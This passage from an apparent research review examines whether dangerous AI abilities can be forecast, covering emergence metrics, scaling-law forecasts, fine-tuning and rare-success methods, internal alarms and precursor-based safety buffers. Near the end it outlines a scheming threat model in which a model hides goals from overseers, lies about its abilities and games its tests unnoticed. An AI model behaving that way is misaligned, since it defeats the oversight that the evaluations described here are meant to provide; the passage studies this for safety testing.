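The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. Copying the later attention patterns into the model as it was just before the leap recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the leap was caused by a change inside the model and not by the metric.

Zhao and colleagues explain how both sides of the dispute could have got their results. They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of models in the successful group rose fairly gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump if one model fell into the failing group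 and the next larger one fell into the successful group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. Two groups also appeared in a similar experiment on MMLU with 80 partly re-randomised copies of a 500-million-parameter language model.

If this holds for the largest models, it complicates safety arguments. The chance that a training run produces an ability changes smoothly, but a company that trains its biggest model once sees only one outcome. Even with an accurate estimate that one run in five would acquire some skill, the company would still have to test its model to find out whether it had the skill.

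Although pass-or-fail metrics can make gradual improvement look sudden, continuous metrics such as average loss can also hide real jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the overall loss into parts for groups of similar examples and found sudden breakthroughs that the smooth average had hidden.

Some studies of small models provide weaker evidence than others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt reorganisation in a model of 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The usual loss curves did not show the change, and Hong and Hong found it with their own measures, including a count of correctly formed words. But a word is correct only if every letter in it is correct, and this kind of measure can produce a false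 jump.

Baherwani and colleagues' experiments are much stronger, but their largest model is tiny by current standards and its tasks were simple. All ten runs at that size learned the repetition task, so luck may stop affecting whether a model learns a given task once models are large enough. It is difficult to check whether luck still matters for harder tasks in frontier models, because that would require training such a model many times.

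### Sharpness and unpredictability

Four years after the original claim, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Part of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means, and neither of the following definitions would tell a developer when to run a test. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases in which a network forms a new and simpler internal description of its subject, as fluid dynamics describes a liquid without following each molecule. This need not happen abruptly. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík thinks arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss the point. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Havlík holds that abilities arise from the joint action of very many simple parts, and that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will reach the state in which an ability appears.

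Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished at the outset between sharp and unpredictable abilities, a distinction that is more useful for safety but that later discussion often blurs. An ability is sharp if performance goes from almost nothing to good over a small increase in scale. It is unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand at what scale that would happen.

An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. If a developer knows how p is changing, and errors are independent, p^L gives the point at which a 100-token task will suddenly become feasible. Other methods have also had some success. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports predicting the jump on MMLU from models trained with up to 4.3 times less computing power. By contrast, in Du and colleagues' exam results, scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, but nobody who had seen only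 models with a higher loss could have known that the climb was about to start.

Unpredictability disrupts a developer's timetable, while sharpness limits how much a model can improve after testing before its safety case no longer holds. Suppose a developer tests a model on an attack that takes 100 steps, and the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. By the formula, it completes the attack in about 0.6 per cent of attempts. If better tools raise its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it completes the attack in 37 per cent of attempts. A safety case that allowed for "modest" gains in accuracy would have allowed this increase in successful attacks.

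*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the length of task that a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s has log s / log p steps. For an even chance of success, that is about 7 steps at 90 per cent accuracy, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Real models do not have constant step accuracy and sometimes correct their mistakes, so these figures are illustrations more than forecasts. But they show why progress that looks slow on short questions can mean rapid growth in the length of task that a model can carry out alone.

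### Which curve matters for harm

Exact match is a harsh metric for measuring progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, but it is close to the right metric for many harms. A break-in that fails at the last step does not expose the data, and a weapon with one essential part missing may not work. When a model has to finish the whole task by itself, the risk follows the pass-or-fail curve, including its sudden rise. Rescoring the test to give partial credit does not change that risk, but it may give the developer earlier warning.

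The position is different when a capable person is using the model. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds alone in 35 per cent of attempts. A user who can spot and repair any single mistake raises that to 74 per cent, because attempts with exactly one error now succeed too. A state laboratory might get a great deal of help from a model that never completes the task unaided. For that kind of misuse, a graded score is a better guide to the harm than a pass-or-fail score, and a developer who waited for the pass-or-fail score to change would respond too late.

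Attackers can also try repeatedly. Suppose a model completes an attack once in 1,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success, so seeing none is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability. If the testers initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the model had this ability, the formula for failed searches lowers that only to about 18 per cent. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts unnoticed has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that small models had low but real accuracy at arithmetic is therefore a practical warning for anyone writing an inability argument.

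The formula can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *LEAD* (2026), which concerns long reasoning tasks, describes models that did most of a task very well but consistently got one step wrong. This made success practically impossible, even with a majority vote over many attempts. Suppose a model always gets 99 steps of a 100-step task right and always gets the other one wrong. Its average step accuracy is 99 per cent, so p^L would predict a 37 per cent success rate, but its true rate is zero. If a later version learns the missing step, the average rises by one percentage point and the success rate goes from zero to 100 per cent. A developer could have inferred from the high average that the earlier model was close, but not how soon it would learn the last step.

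### Choosing the metric beforehand

A continuous metric can give warning of an ability only if somebody is using it before the ability appears. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which tasks had produced jumps when they looked for a way of scoring them that removed the jumps. This was a fair test of their explanation but not a forecast, and with some 40 metrics to choose from, at least one will probably give a smooth curve. They raise a similar worry about the jumps themselves, since among so many combinations of tasks, metrics and models, some would show a jump by chance.

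*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a metric fine enough to register very rare successes in small models. In the limitations section, the researchers acknowledge that for the tasks that showed emergence, they had only fitted a curve to results they already had and were still a long way from predicting performance.

Choosing a metric is also harder for dangerous abilities than for addition. The answer to an addition problem is known, so a tester can count the wrong digits or look up the probability the model gave the right ones. For an attack that nobody has carried out, there is no correct text to compare the model's output with. Testers can list steps and give credit for each, as many hacking exercises allow, but the list follows the route its writers had in mind, so a model might score poorly while improving at another route.

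The experiments are therefore not enough to support Schaeffer's assurance that people should be able to see general intelligence coming. To predict an ability this way, someone must have named it, chosen a graded measure of it in advance, and found that the measure follows a trend that continues up to the point of danger. That may be achievable for some named abilities. But the argument about metrics concerns tasks that people had already thought to set, and as Wei points out, nobody has tested models on every possible task.

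## Predicting a named ability from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A developer who has named a dangerous ability and has a test for it can try to forecast when a model will pass. Before a training run, the developer can use evidence from smaller models. During the run, the developer can also examine checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. The forecast would come before anyone could test the finished model, early enough to affect whether the run goes ahead and when safeguards have to be ready. Researchers have made progress on such forecasts since 2023, though mostly on exam-style questions and short programming problems.

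### From computing power to a test score

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well before they train it, because loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. Predicting a test score from the loss takes another step. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the usual method assumes that the average loss on ordinary text contains all the information needed to predict performance on every task, and that each score follows an S-shaped curve from the level of guessing up to a ceiling.

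Schaeffer, whose earlier work attributed sudden abilities to the metric, later looked for the point at which predictability breaks down. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a multiple-choice score through its stages:

1. The model gives the right answer a log probability, measured against everything it could have written next.
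2. Testers convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. They discard everything except the listed options and rescale, so that the options' probabilities add up to one.
4. They take the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and mark it right or wrong.

The researchers used five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result at each stage correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions at the first stage. Converting to ordinary probabilities left the ordering of the models unchanged. After the third stage, only about 40 per cent of questions still had a correlation above 0.75, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, one of the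 smooth metrics that Schaeffer had earlier recommended, did not restore the correlation lost at the third stage.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it depends on how the model distributes probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, at 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets all of it. A forecast of the 0.4 alone therefore can't determine whether the model answers correctly. Averaging over many questions doesn't help, because a shift of probability between two wrong options on one question need not cancel a shift on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow, but for a given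 probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

Replacing multiple-choice tests with open questions would not remove the problem. A model answers an open question with the answer it rates most probable, so it may still answer wrongly even as the probability of the right answer steadily rises.

### How often task forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether scores followed the form y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where y is the score, x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. Scores on 18 of the tasks (39 per cent) fitted closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend.

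Lourie and colleagues' 39 per cent is the share of tasks on which a curve closely fitted results they already had. Other researchers have cited it as the share on which scores can be extrapolated, but forecasting new results is a harder test. A curve that fits existing results can still be wrong beyond them, while scores on some of the tasks that failed might follow a curve of another shape.

They also found that details of the experiment could change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell as models improved in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another. The two sets used some of the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer options. On another test, scores showed no trend because the models were too similar in loss. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training collections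 appeared to produce better models. A developer therefore can't assume that a law published for one set of models holds for its own models.

Apple researchers got a more favourable result by leaving out the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from computing power with the formula

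−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each test. Schaeffer's 2023 argument about exact answers gives a curve of the same shape. If α were 0.3, each tenfold increase in computing power would halve −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would improve to 1 per cent, then 10 per cent, then 32 per cent with successive tenfold increases.

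Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was about two percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on a set of mathematical word problems called GSM8K. When they predicted the loss first and then the score, their average errors were more than four points because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

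This is compatible with the finding of Lourie, Hu and Cho, because the Apple team set narrower conditions. It excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such low scores were too noisy. The method therefore works only once the ability has begun to show. The team also kept the mixture of training data fixed. When it switched to general web text, its models' scores on mathematics and programming fell to the level of guessing, so a forecast made for one mixture would have been badly wrong for the other. The team predicted scores only for the end of pretraining, before the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent.

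Researchers can predict an ability much further ahead if it is already visible. As Krajewski and colleagues note, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Those small models could already solve some of the problems.

### Better small experiments

Some forecasts may have failed because the small models behind them were badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to the settings a developer chooses for a run, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. They fitted a scaling law for the loss to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could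 see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Such a search is practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Their predictions held over roughly a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that, curves fitted to separate samples of small runs diverged, though they agreed near the data. In a comparison of two network designs, the predicted winner at large scale depended on whether the researchers assumed that both would eventually reach the same loss. A safety case that cites a single extrapolated curve does not show this uncertainty.

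The 2026 work relies on a pattern that Du and colleagues also found, in which models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. It does not offer a way to forecast task scores, but the pattern could be useful in safety arguments. A developer that redesigns a network and reaches the same loss with the same training data has some reason to expect no new abilities, including ones that nobody has named. However, developers usually change their data between generations of models, and Lourie and colleagues warn that loss is then no longer a reliable stand-in for ability.

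### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

If every available model is still guessing, there is no rising curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information out of such models. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, and it allows weaker models to do the task than could manage it from a prompt. With more examples, still weaker models succeed. The method uses this shift to estimate when a model that has had no fine-tuning will begin to succeed:

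1. Collect checkpoints that all still perform at about the level of guessing when prompted in the ordinary way.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, D, find the loss E at which scores start to rise. The assumed curve is flat until the loss falls to E and then climbs in a straight line.
4. Fit the formula E = k(log D)^α + C to show how the onset moves as the amount of data changes. Here k, α and C are constants.
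5. Follow the curve back until D is only the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The value of E at that point is the forecast.

In practice the researchers fit the third and fourth steps together. They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using checkpoints with 3 billion parameters to predict the onset in models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which scores began to rise.

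They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. The longest lead in computing power was 4.3-fold, on MMLU, followed by 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA. A developer whose next model will use ten times as much computing power as its last could not rely on this method before training starts, but might get a forecast partway through the run.

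Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of them. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent. Using their method, the researchers estimated that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check this because there was no larger Llama 2 model.

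In the APPS forecast, the 70-billion-parameter model's loss was about 0.15 away from the predicted onset. At that scale, a forecast with an error of 0.1 would still count as a success, but it could misjudge the necessary model size by a factor of two or more. The forecasts on the four easier tasks were often off by less than 0.1, but a developer planning safeguards would need to convert the error into model size or months.

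Random variation between training runs is another source of error. Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed can determine whether an ability seems to arrive suddenly or smoothly. The OpenLLaMA forecasts used checkpoints from a single training run, and the APPS forecast used one model of each size, so neither measures how much the onset would vary between runs.

To apply the method to a dangerous ability, the developer would need training examples, often at least a few hundred, and would have to teach its models the dangerous task. A developer making a serious inability argument should already be doing something like this as part of elicitation. The score after fine-tuning would also show what a customer with fine-tuning access might get from the model today. The method is least proven for long agentic tasks. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when a task combines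 many skills, and they do not know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which an ability appears.

### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in several thousand attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced a method called PassUntil to measure these rare successes. Testers sample the model's answers to each question until it has answered correctly a set number of times, usually once or twice. If it needs K attempts to get r right answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. Testers stop after about 100,000 attempts per question, so they can detect success rates near one in 100,000.

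The researchers then assume that the success rate follows exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. If so, a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log N is a straight line, and extending the line gives the forecast. Because models improve on easy questions earlier than on hard ones, the researchers got better results by fitting a separate line for each question and averaging the predictions. For questions so hard that small models never succeeded, they estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

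Researchers trained two series of models on different data, and predicted the performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from models with at most 1.5 billion.

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming problems, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
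| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05 per cent error that the researchers feature in their summary is the smallest of the four. Even the 19 per cent error would be good enough for planning, since it is the difference between about 2.6 and 3.1 successes per thousand attempts. The more serious limitation is that the target model used only about 2.6 times as much training compute as the largest model used to make the forecast, so the result does not show that the method can predict further ahead than fine-tuning can.

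Five of another eight tasks, which required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, showed what Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. Success rates rose smoothly but curved upward from the straight line, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. Long chains of steps can't explain this. The researchers proved that if each step follows the straight line, success on the whole task bends the other way, because the hardest step increasingly limits it.

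They suggest instead that a network can contain more than one way of doing a task. In small models a crude method produces nearly all the successes, and testers unknowingly fit their line to it. A better method improves faster with scale and eventually produces most of them. A curve based on two such methods matched the data more closely, though it had more constants to adjust. If the explanation is right, even a precise record of rare successes in small models can mislead, because those successes may come from a different method than the one that matters in large models.

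PassUntil also needs a quick and reliable way to mark answers. A computer can mark a program by running it, or check whether a model has found the hidden text in a hacking exercise, but nobody can run 100,000 laboratory experiments to see whether a model's instructions work. Long tasks are expensive even when a computer can mark them. AISI's long hacking runs cost about $10 each, so 100,000 attempts at one exercise would cost about $1 million. The method does not yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes.

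### Following an expert's solution

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a fairly high probability to each step of a correct solution. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compared three ways of predicting how often models solve problems when allowed several attempts. All three were about equally accurate, but the one based on the probability a model assigned to a reference solution was the most stable, with fitted constants that settled across almost five orders of magnitude of computing power. It is still unclear why this method works so well, since the reference is only one of many correct solutions to most problems.

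Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. A proxy metric is a measurement that takes little compute and is used to predict performance on a task without testing it directly. The researchers give the model a problem and an expert's written solution. At each point in the solution, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token but does not have to write anything. The researchers compare these probabilities with what the expert wrote next. They record, for instance, whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely choices and how uncertain the model was. They then average over the solution, sometimes giving more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain. Ten measurements combined with eight ways of weighting them give 80 proxy metrics.

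The researchers first used the 80 metrics to rank 18 existing models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Three strong AI models supplied the "expert" solutions. The researchers used four of the tests to learn how to combine the metrics, then ranked the models on the other two, and repeated this for every such split. The average rank correlation with the models' true scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship. The correlation was only 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.54 for the best single metric, chosen without looking at the held-out tests. The experiment tested how well the metrics distinguish strong existing models from weak ones and involved no prediction of the future. That could still help a developer who cannot safely or cheaply run the real task.

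In another experiment, which came closer to a forecast, researchers tried to predict which of 25 collections of training text would produce the best model with a billion parameters. Using proxy metrics on much smaller models, they correctly picked the better collection in more than 85 per cent of pairs, with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute. Testing small models directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy, because most of those models were too weak for their scores to be informative. A developer might use the same approach to predict which of several data mixtures would teach a model most about a dangerous subject, though nobody has tested it for that purpose.

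The longest forecast used a single training run, of OLMo-3-7B. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps, then compared the predictions with the model's accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points when predicting from proxy metrics, 5.9 from loss and 5.5 from computing power. They chose the proxy for each test using only early checkpoints, which guards against picking a smooth metric in hindsight.

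The errors behind this average varied widely between tests. Proxy metrics had the smallest error on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, predictions from proxy metrics were off by 0.3 points, while those from loss were off by 9.4. On a set of elementary science questions, predictions from proxy metrics were off by 6.9 points, while those from computing power were almost exactly right. A developer forecasting a single dangerous ability could not count on the average result. The 18-fold range also can't be compared directly with Snell's fourfold one, because on HellaSwag, at least, the early checkpoints already showed a clear trend in accuracy.

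For the hard reasoning tests, the researchers extrapolated the proxy metrics themselves across a roughly fourfold increase in computing power, with an average error of only 3 per cent of each metric's range. They did not show that the extrapolated values would predict when accuracy on those tests would rise. They had no results for agents, and all the forecasts came from one architecture at one size.

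Proxy metrics suit some dangerous abilities better than the other methods, because nobody has to carry out the task. A biologist could write a solution under secure conditions, and the developer could measure how well successive models follow it. But a model that was getting better at a different route to the same harm might show little improvement, because the score measures resemblance to the biologist's solution.

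### Signals inside the network

All the methods so far rely on a model's outputs. Researchers have also looked for changes inside a network that come before an ability appears, and two well-studied examples encouraged them to think such changes exist.

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new examples right. This is easiest to see in small networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network's score on the training examples is already perfect during the delay, so it does not help predict the improvement. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a similar delay in a language model with 7 billion parameters. This model sends each input through a selection of its internal parts, and the routes became more alike and more consistent as it moved from memorising to generalising. Researchers could therefore use the routes to follow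 the change without a separate test, but this gives less notice than predicting the change in advance.

The other example is the induction head, a component of a model's attention that continues repeated patterns. If a text has already mentioned "Piper Alpha" and the word "Piper" comes up again, the induction head makes "Alpha" a likely next word. It depends on another component, the previous-token head, which records, for each word, the word before it. The induction head uses this record to find the word that followed "Piper" last time. The previous-token head forms first, so it could be an early warning of the induction head.

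*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) shows that the time at which induction heads form depends on how much text is in each training step, how much text the model sees at once, and how often pairs of words recur. A prediction based on such factors gives the same time for every run that shares them. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict the time for each individual run.

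Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The ability to copy repeated patterns appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that went off when the previous-token head reached a set strength gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training. The models triggered this alarm in almost the same order as they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on training loss matched the order just as well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so a high correlation alone is little evidence that a warning will come early enough to use.

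To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then tested the rule on new runs with settings not used to develop it. It predicted the right interval in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language.

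These successes depended on the previous-token head being useful only for copying in those languages, so that it formed only where copying was possible. Howe then built a language in which knowing the previous word helped the model even without copying. In ten networks that could not learn to copy, the head formed anyway, so the alarm was false every time.

Before running this test, Howe had prepared a stricter rule that would raise an alarm only if the previous-token head was strong and the model had improved slightly at copying by the same checkpoint. Neither signal was reliable alone in the misleading language, but the combination gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. Among the ten networks that did learn to copy, it ranked all ten correctly by when they learned, with a median warning of 1,900 steps.

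Halving the learning rate, or the amount of text in each step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability, so a forecast that the ability would appear 975 steps after the alarm would have failed. Howe found that the alarm came fairly consistently at about 84 per cent of the steps needed to reach the ability. By that rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means the ability should appear at around step 5,950, though Howe's range is 5,550 to 6,800. The rule held in all five runs of a further test with a new learning rate.

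This is one author's work on one simple ability in very small models, trained on a single graphics card. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments when using the appropriate version of the rule. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Howe also found that the previous-token head formed before the copying ability in three families of published language models. But the models' developers released too few checkpoints, and too few runs with the same settings, to test whether the alarm could have predicted when the ability would form in each run.

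In Howe's experiments on grokking, which covered 466 runs, the alarms best at avoiding false warnings under normal training stopped giving useful warnings when Howe changed how the networks trained. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but new runs showed that it was largely detecting Howe's changes to the training. A company that revises its training methods with each model would have to revalidate its alarms each time.

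### What has to be known beforehand

To use Howe's method on a frontier model, a developer would first need to know which internal change comes before the ability. Researchers know this for induction heads, but not for most of the abilities that worry them. To measure false alarms, the developer would also need comparison runs in which the ability could not form. Howe suggests making these runs by removing the training data that the ability is learned from, which requires knowing what that data is.

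The forecasts based on outputs also start from a named ability and a way to measure it. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task done correctly, PassUntil needs a way to mark thousands of attempts, and proxy metrics need a written solution. A developer can have all of these for breaking into a practice network, and a forecast could help it decide when to test and how soon to prepare safeguards. But the developer has no examples, marking scheme or expert to ask for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, and it does not know which circuit to watch.

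## Precursor capabilities and safety buffers

AI companies' safety policies mostly rely on a simpler kind of warning. The developer picks an easier ability that it expects to arrive before the dangerous one, called a precursor capability, and keeps testing for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Work out how future models could cause harm.
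2. Choose precursors that should appear before the abilities needed for that harm.
3. Design tasks that test for the precursors.
4. Try to get the current model to do the tasks.
5. If it succeeds, stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

A developer worried that a model may become able to break into a well-defended company network might test whether it can already break into a small, badly defended one. The score at which the developer starts to act is the alert threshold, and the distance from there to the capability threshold is the safety buffer. The developer needs to know that the precursor will appear before the dangerous ability, and by how much, but does not need to know when the dangerous ability will arrive.

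### When a missing precursor is reassuring

If no model can have the dangerous ability without the precursor, a model that lacks the precursor is safe in that respect. If the precursor only tends to come first, its absence is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose nine out of ten models with the dangerous ability also have the precursor, and the test detects the precursor in nine out of ten models that have it. The test then misses 19 per cent of the dangerous models.

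A record of past models can't establish that a precursor is necessary. If the precursor came first in all ten model families examined, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even this bound assumes that the families are independent, but developers train most large models in similar ways on similar text.

The precursor doesn't have to lead to the dangerous ability. When it doesn't, as in Howe's misleading language, the false alarm wastes a developer's time and money, and its staff may learn to ignore the next one. But a safety case fails because of the opposite error, in which the dangerous ability appears without the precursor.

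Some precursors are necessary almost by definition. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. They argue that developers cannot rigorously justify most other claims that one ability must come before another, because nobody understands well enough how abilities arise in these models. A model may gain the later ability without the precursor, though people tend to assume that models learn things in the order that humans do.

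The model may also not need a precursor skill that an attack requires if somebody else has it. For example, a chemist with good laboratory skills can use a model that has none. To assess misuse, the developer therefore has to consider what the model and its user can do together.

The surest prerequisites for a dangerous capability are often the least useful to test for. Any model that could write an attack program can read English, but so can every model on the market, which means a reading test gives no warning. A precursor closer to the dangerous capability is a much better indicator of danger, but it leaves less time to act.

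### What else the method assumes

Necessity shows only that today's model lacks the dangerous ability. To conclude that it is safe to go on and build the next one, a developer has to assume more. *Declare and Justify* lists seven assumptions:

1. The developer has considered every relevant way in which the next models could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors.
3. The dangerous abilities cannot develop without the precursors.
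4. The testers have drawn out the precursors if the model has them.
5. The gap between precursor and dangerous ability is large enough, and the tests frequent enough, to catch the precursor in time.
6. The developer is tracking everything that makes its models more capable.
7. Its forecasts of what future models can do are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart are most hopeful about tracking what goes into a model. Developers know their own computing power, data and training methods, and a regulator could require them to report these honestly. Accurate forecasts are harder. Forecasters normally earn trust through a track record, but none existed, and there may be too few generations of models left to build one before the models become dangerous.

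They think a developer might one day justify the first assumption for misuse, but not for a model acting on its own initiative, because no method exists to predict when a model will be able to exploit something its testers never considered.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. If they are right that developers could not justify many of the assumptions in 2024, a strict regulator would have had to halt frontier development immediately. A reader who thinks that goes too far can still use the list of assumptions as a set of defeaters. A reviewer can question a developer about each one when the developer argues that the next model will be safe because the alert has not gone off.

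### In time, too late or not at all

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart describe three patterns the warning could follow. They picture a line along which models become more capable, with tests at intervals. After each test that finds no precursor, the developer may continue for a certain distance but must test again before reaching the end of it, because confidence fades along the way.

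In the intended pattern, a test finds the precursor while the dangerous ability is still some way off, so the developer has time to install safeguards. In the second pattern, the precursor also appears first, but the dangerous ability follows before the next scheduled test, so testers do not find the precursor in time. In the third pattern, the precursor never appears before the dangerous ability, so even more frequent testing would not have given a warning.

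More frequent tests or a lower alert threshold can fix the second pattern but not the third. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that the third could arise if some other change produced both abilities. For example, a training method that made models generally better at long tasks might improve their performance on both the small network and the well-defended one in the same release. A better way of drawing out abilities could do the same for an existing model.

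A model may also have most parts of a dangerous ability and pick up the rest while it works, from its instructions or documents it reads. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model which narrowly fails every component task could look safe but still be able to learn enough to succeed. A developer who tests each precursor separately should therefore treat several near misses as a warning.

Early warning matters most when a model might act against its developer, because such a model could do harm before anyone has finished testing it. The seven assumptions are also hardest to justify for this kind of risk.

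### Zones of increasing danger

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of the testing organisation Apollo Research propose a more systematic way to choose precursors. They would divide the path to each dangerous ability into zones, ending at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They count a skill as a precursor only if the next step would be impossible without it. They took the idea from event trees, which engineers use to trace how an accident at a nuclear plant could unfold.

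One illustration of precursor capabilities is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. These in turn require being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools. Lock-picking is much closer to the crime than good hand-eye coordination, which is necessary for many activities, most of them harmless.

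The main example is scheming. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. In later zones, it can reason that its goals differ from those of its overseers and that they could stop it if they found out. It can then pursue goals covertly and lie about what it can do, at first under weak oversight and later under strong oversight. Finally, it can game its tests without anyone noticing.

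Pistillo and Stix's approach deals with the problem of necessity better than a list of warning signs does. They observe that companies' policies had mostly set capability levels that need not be causally related. OpenAI, for example, had broken autonomy down into components including problem solving, understanding programming and acquiring resources. A model might plausibly gain some of these in any order. In the scheming example, the order is partly a matter of logic, because a model can't plan to undermine its oversight unless it can reason that the oversight exists.

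But even when logic fixes the order in which capabilities appear, the gap between them could be small. One new model might pass through several zones at once, which would fit Barnett and Thiergart's second or third pattern. A model could also get outside help with a precursor capability it lacks, as a thief who can't pick a lock could hire a locksmith.

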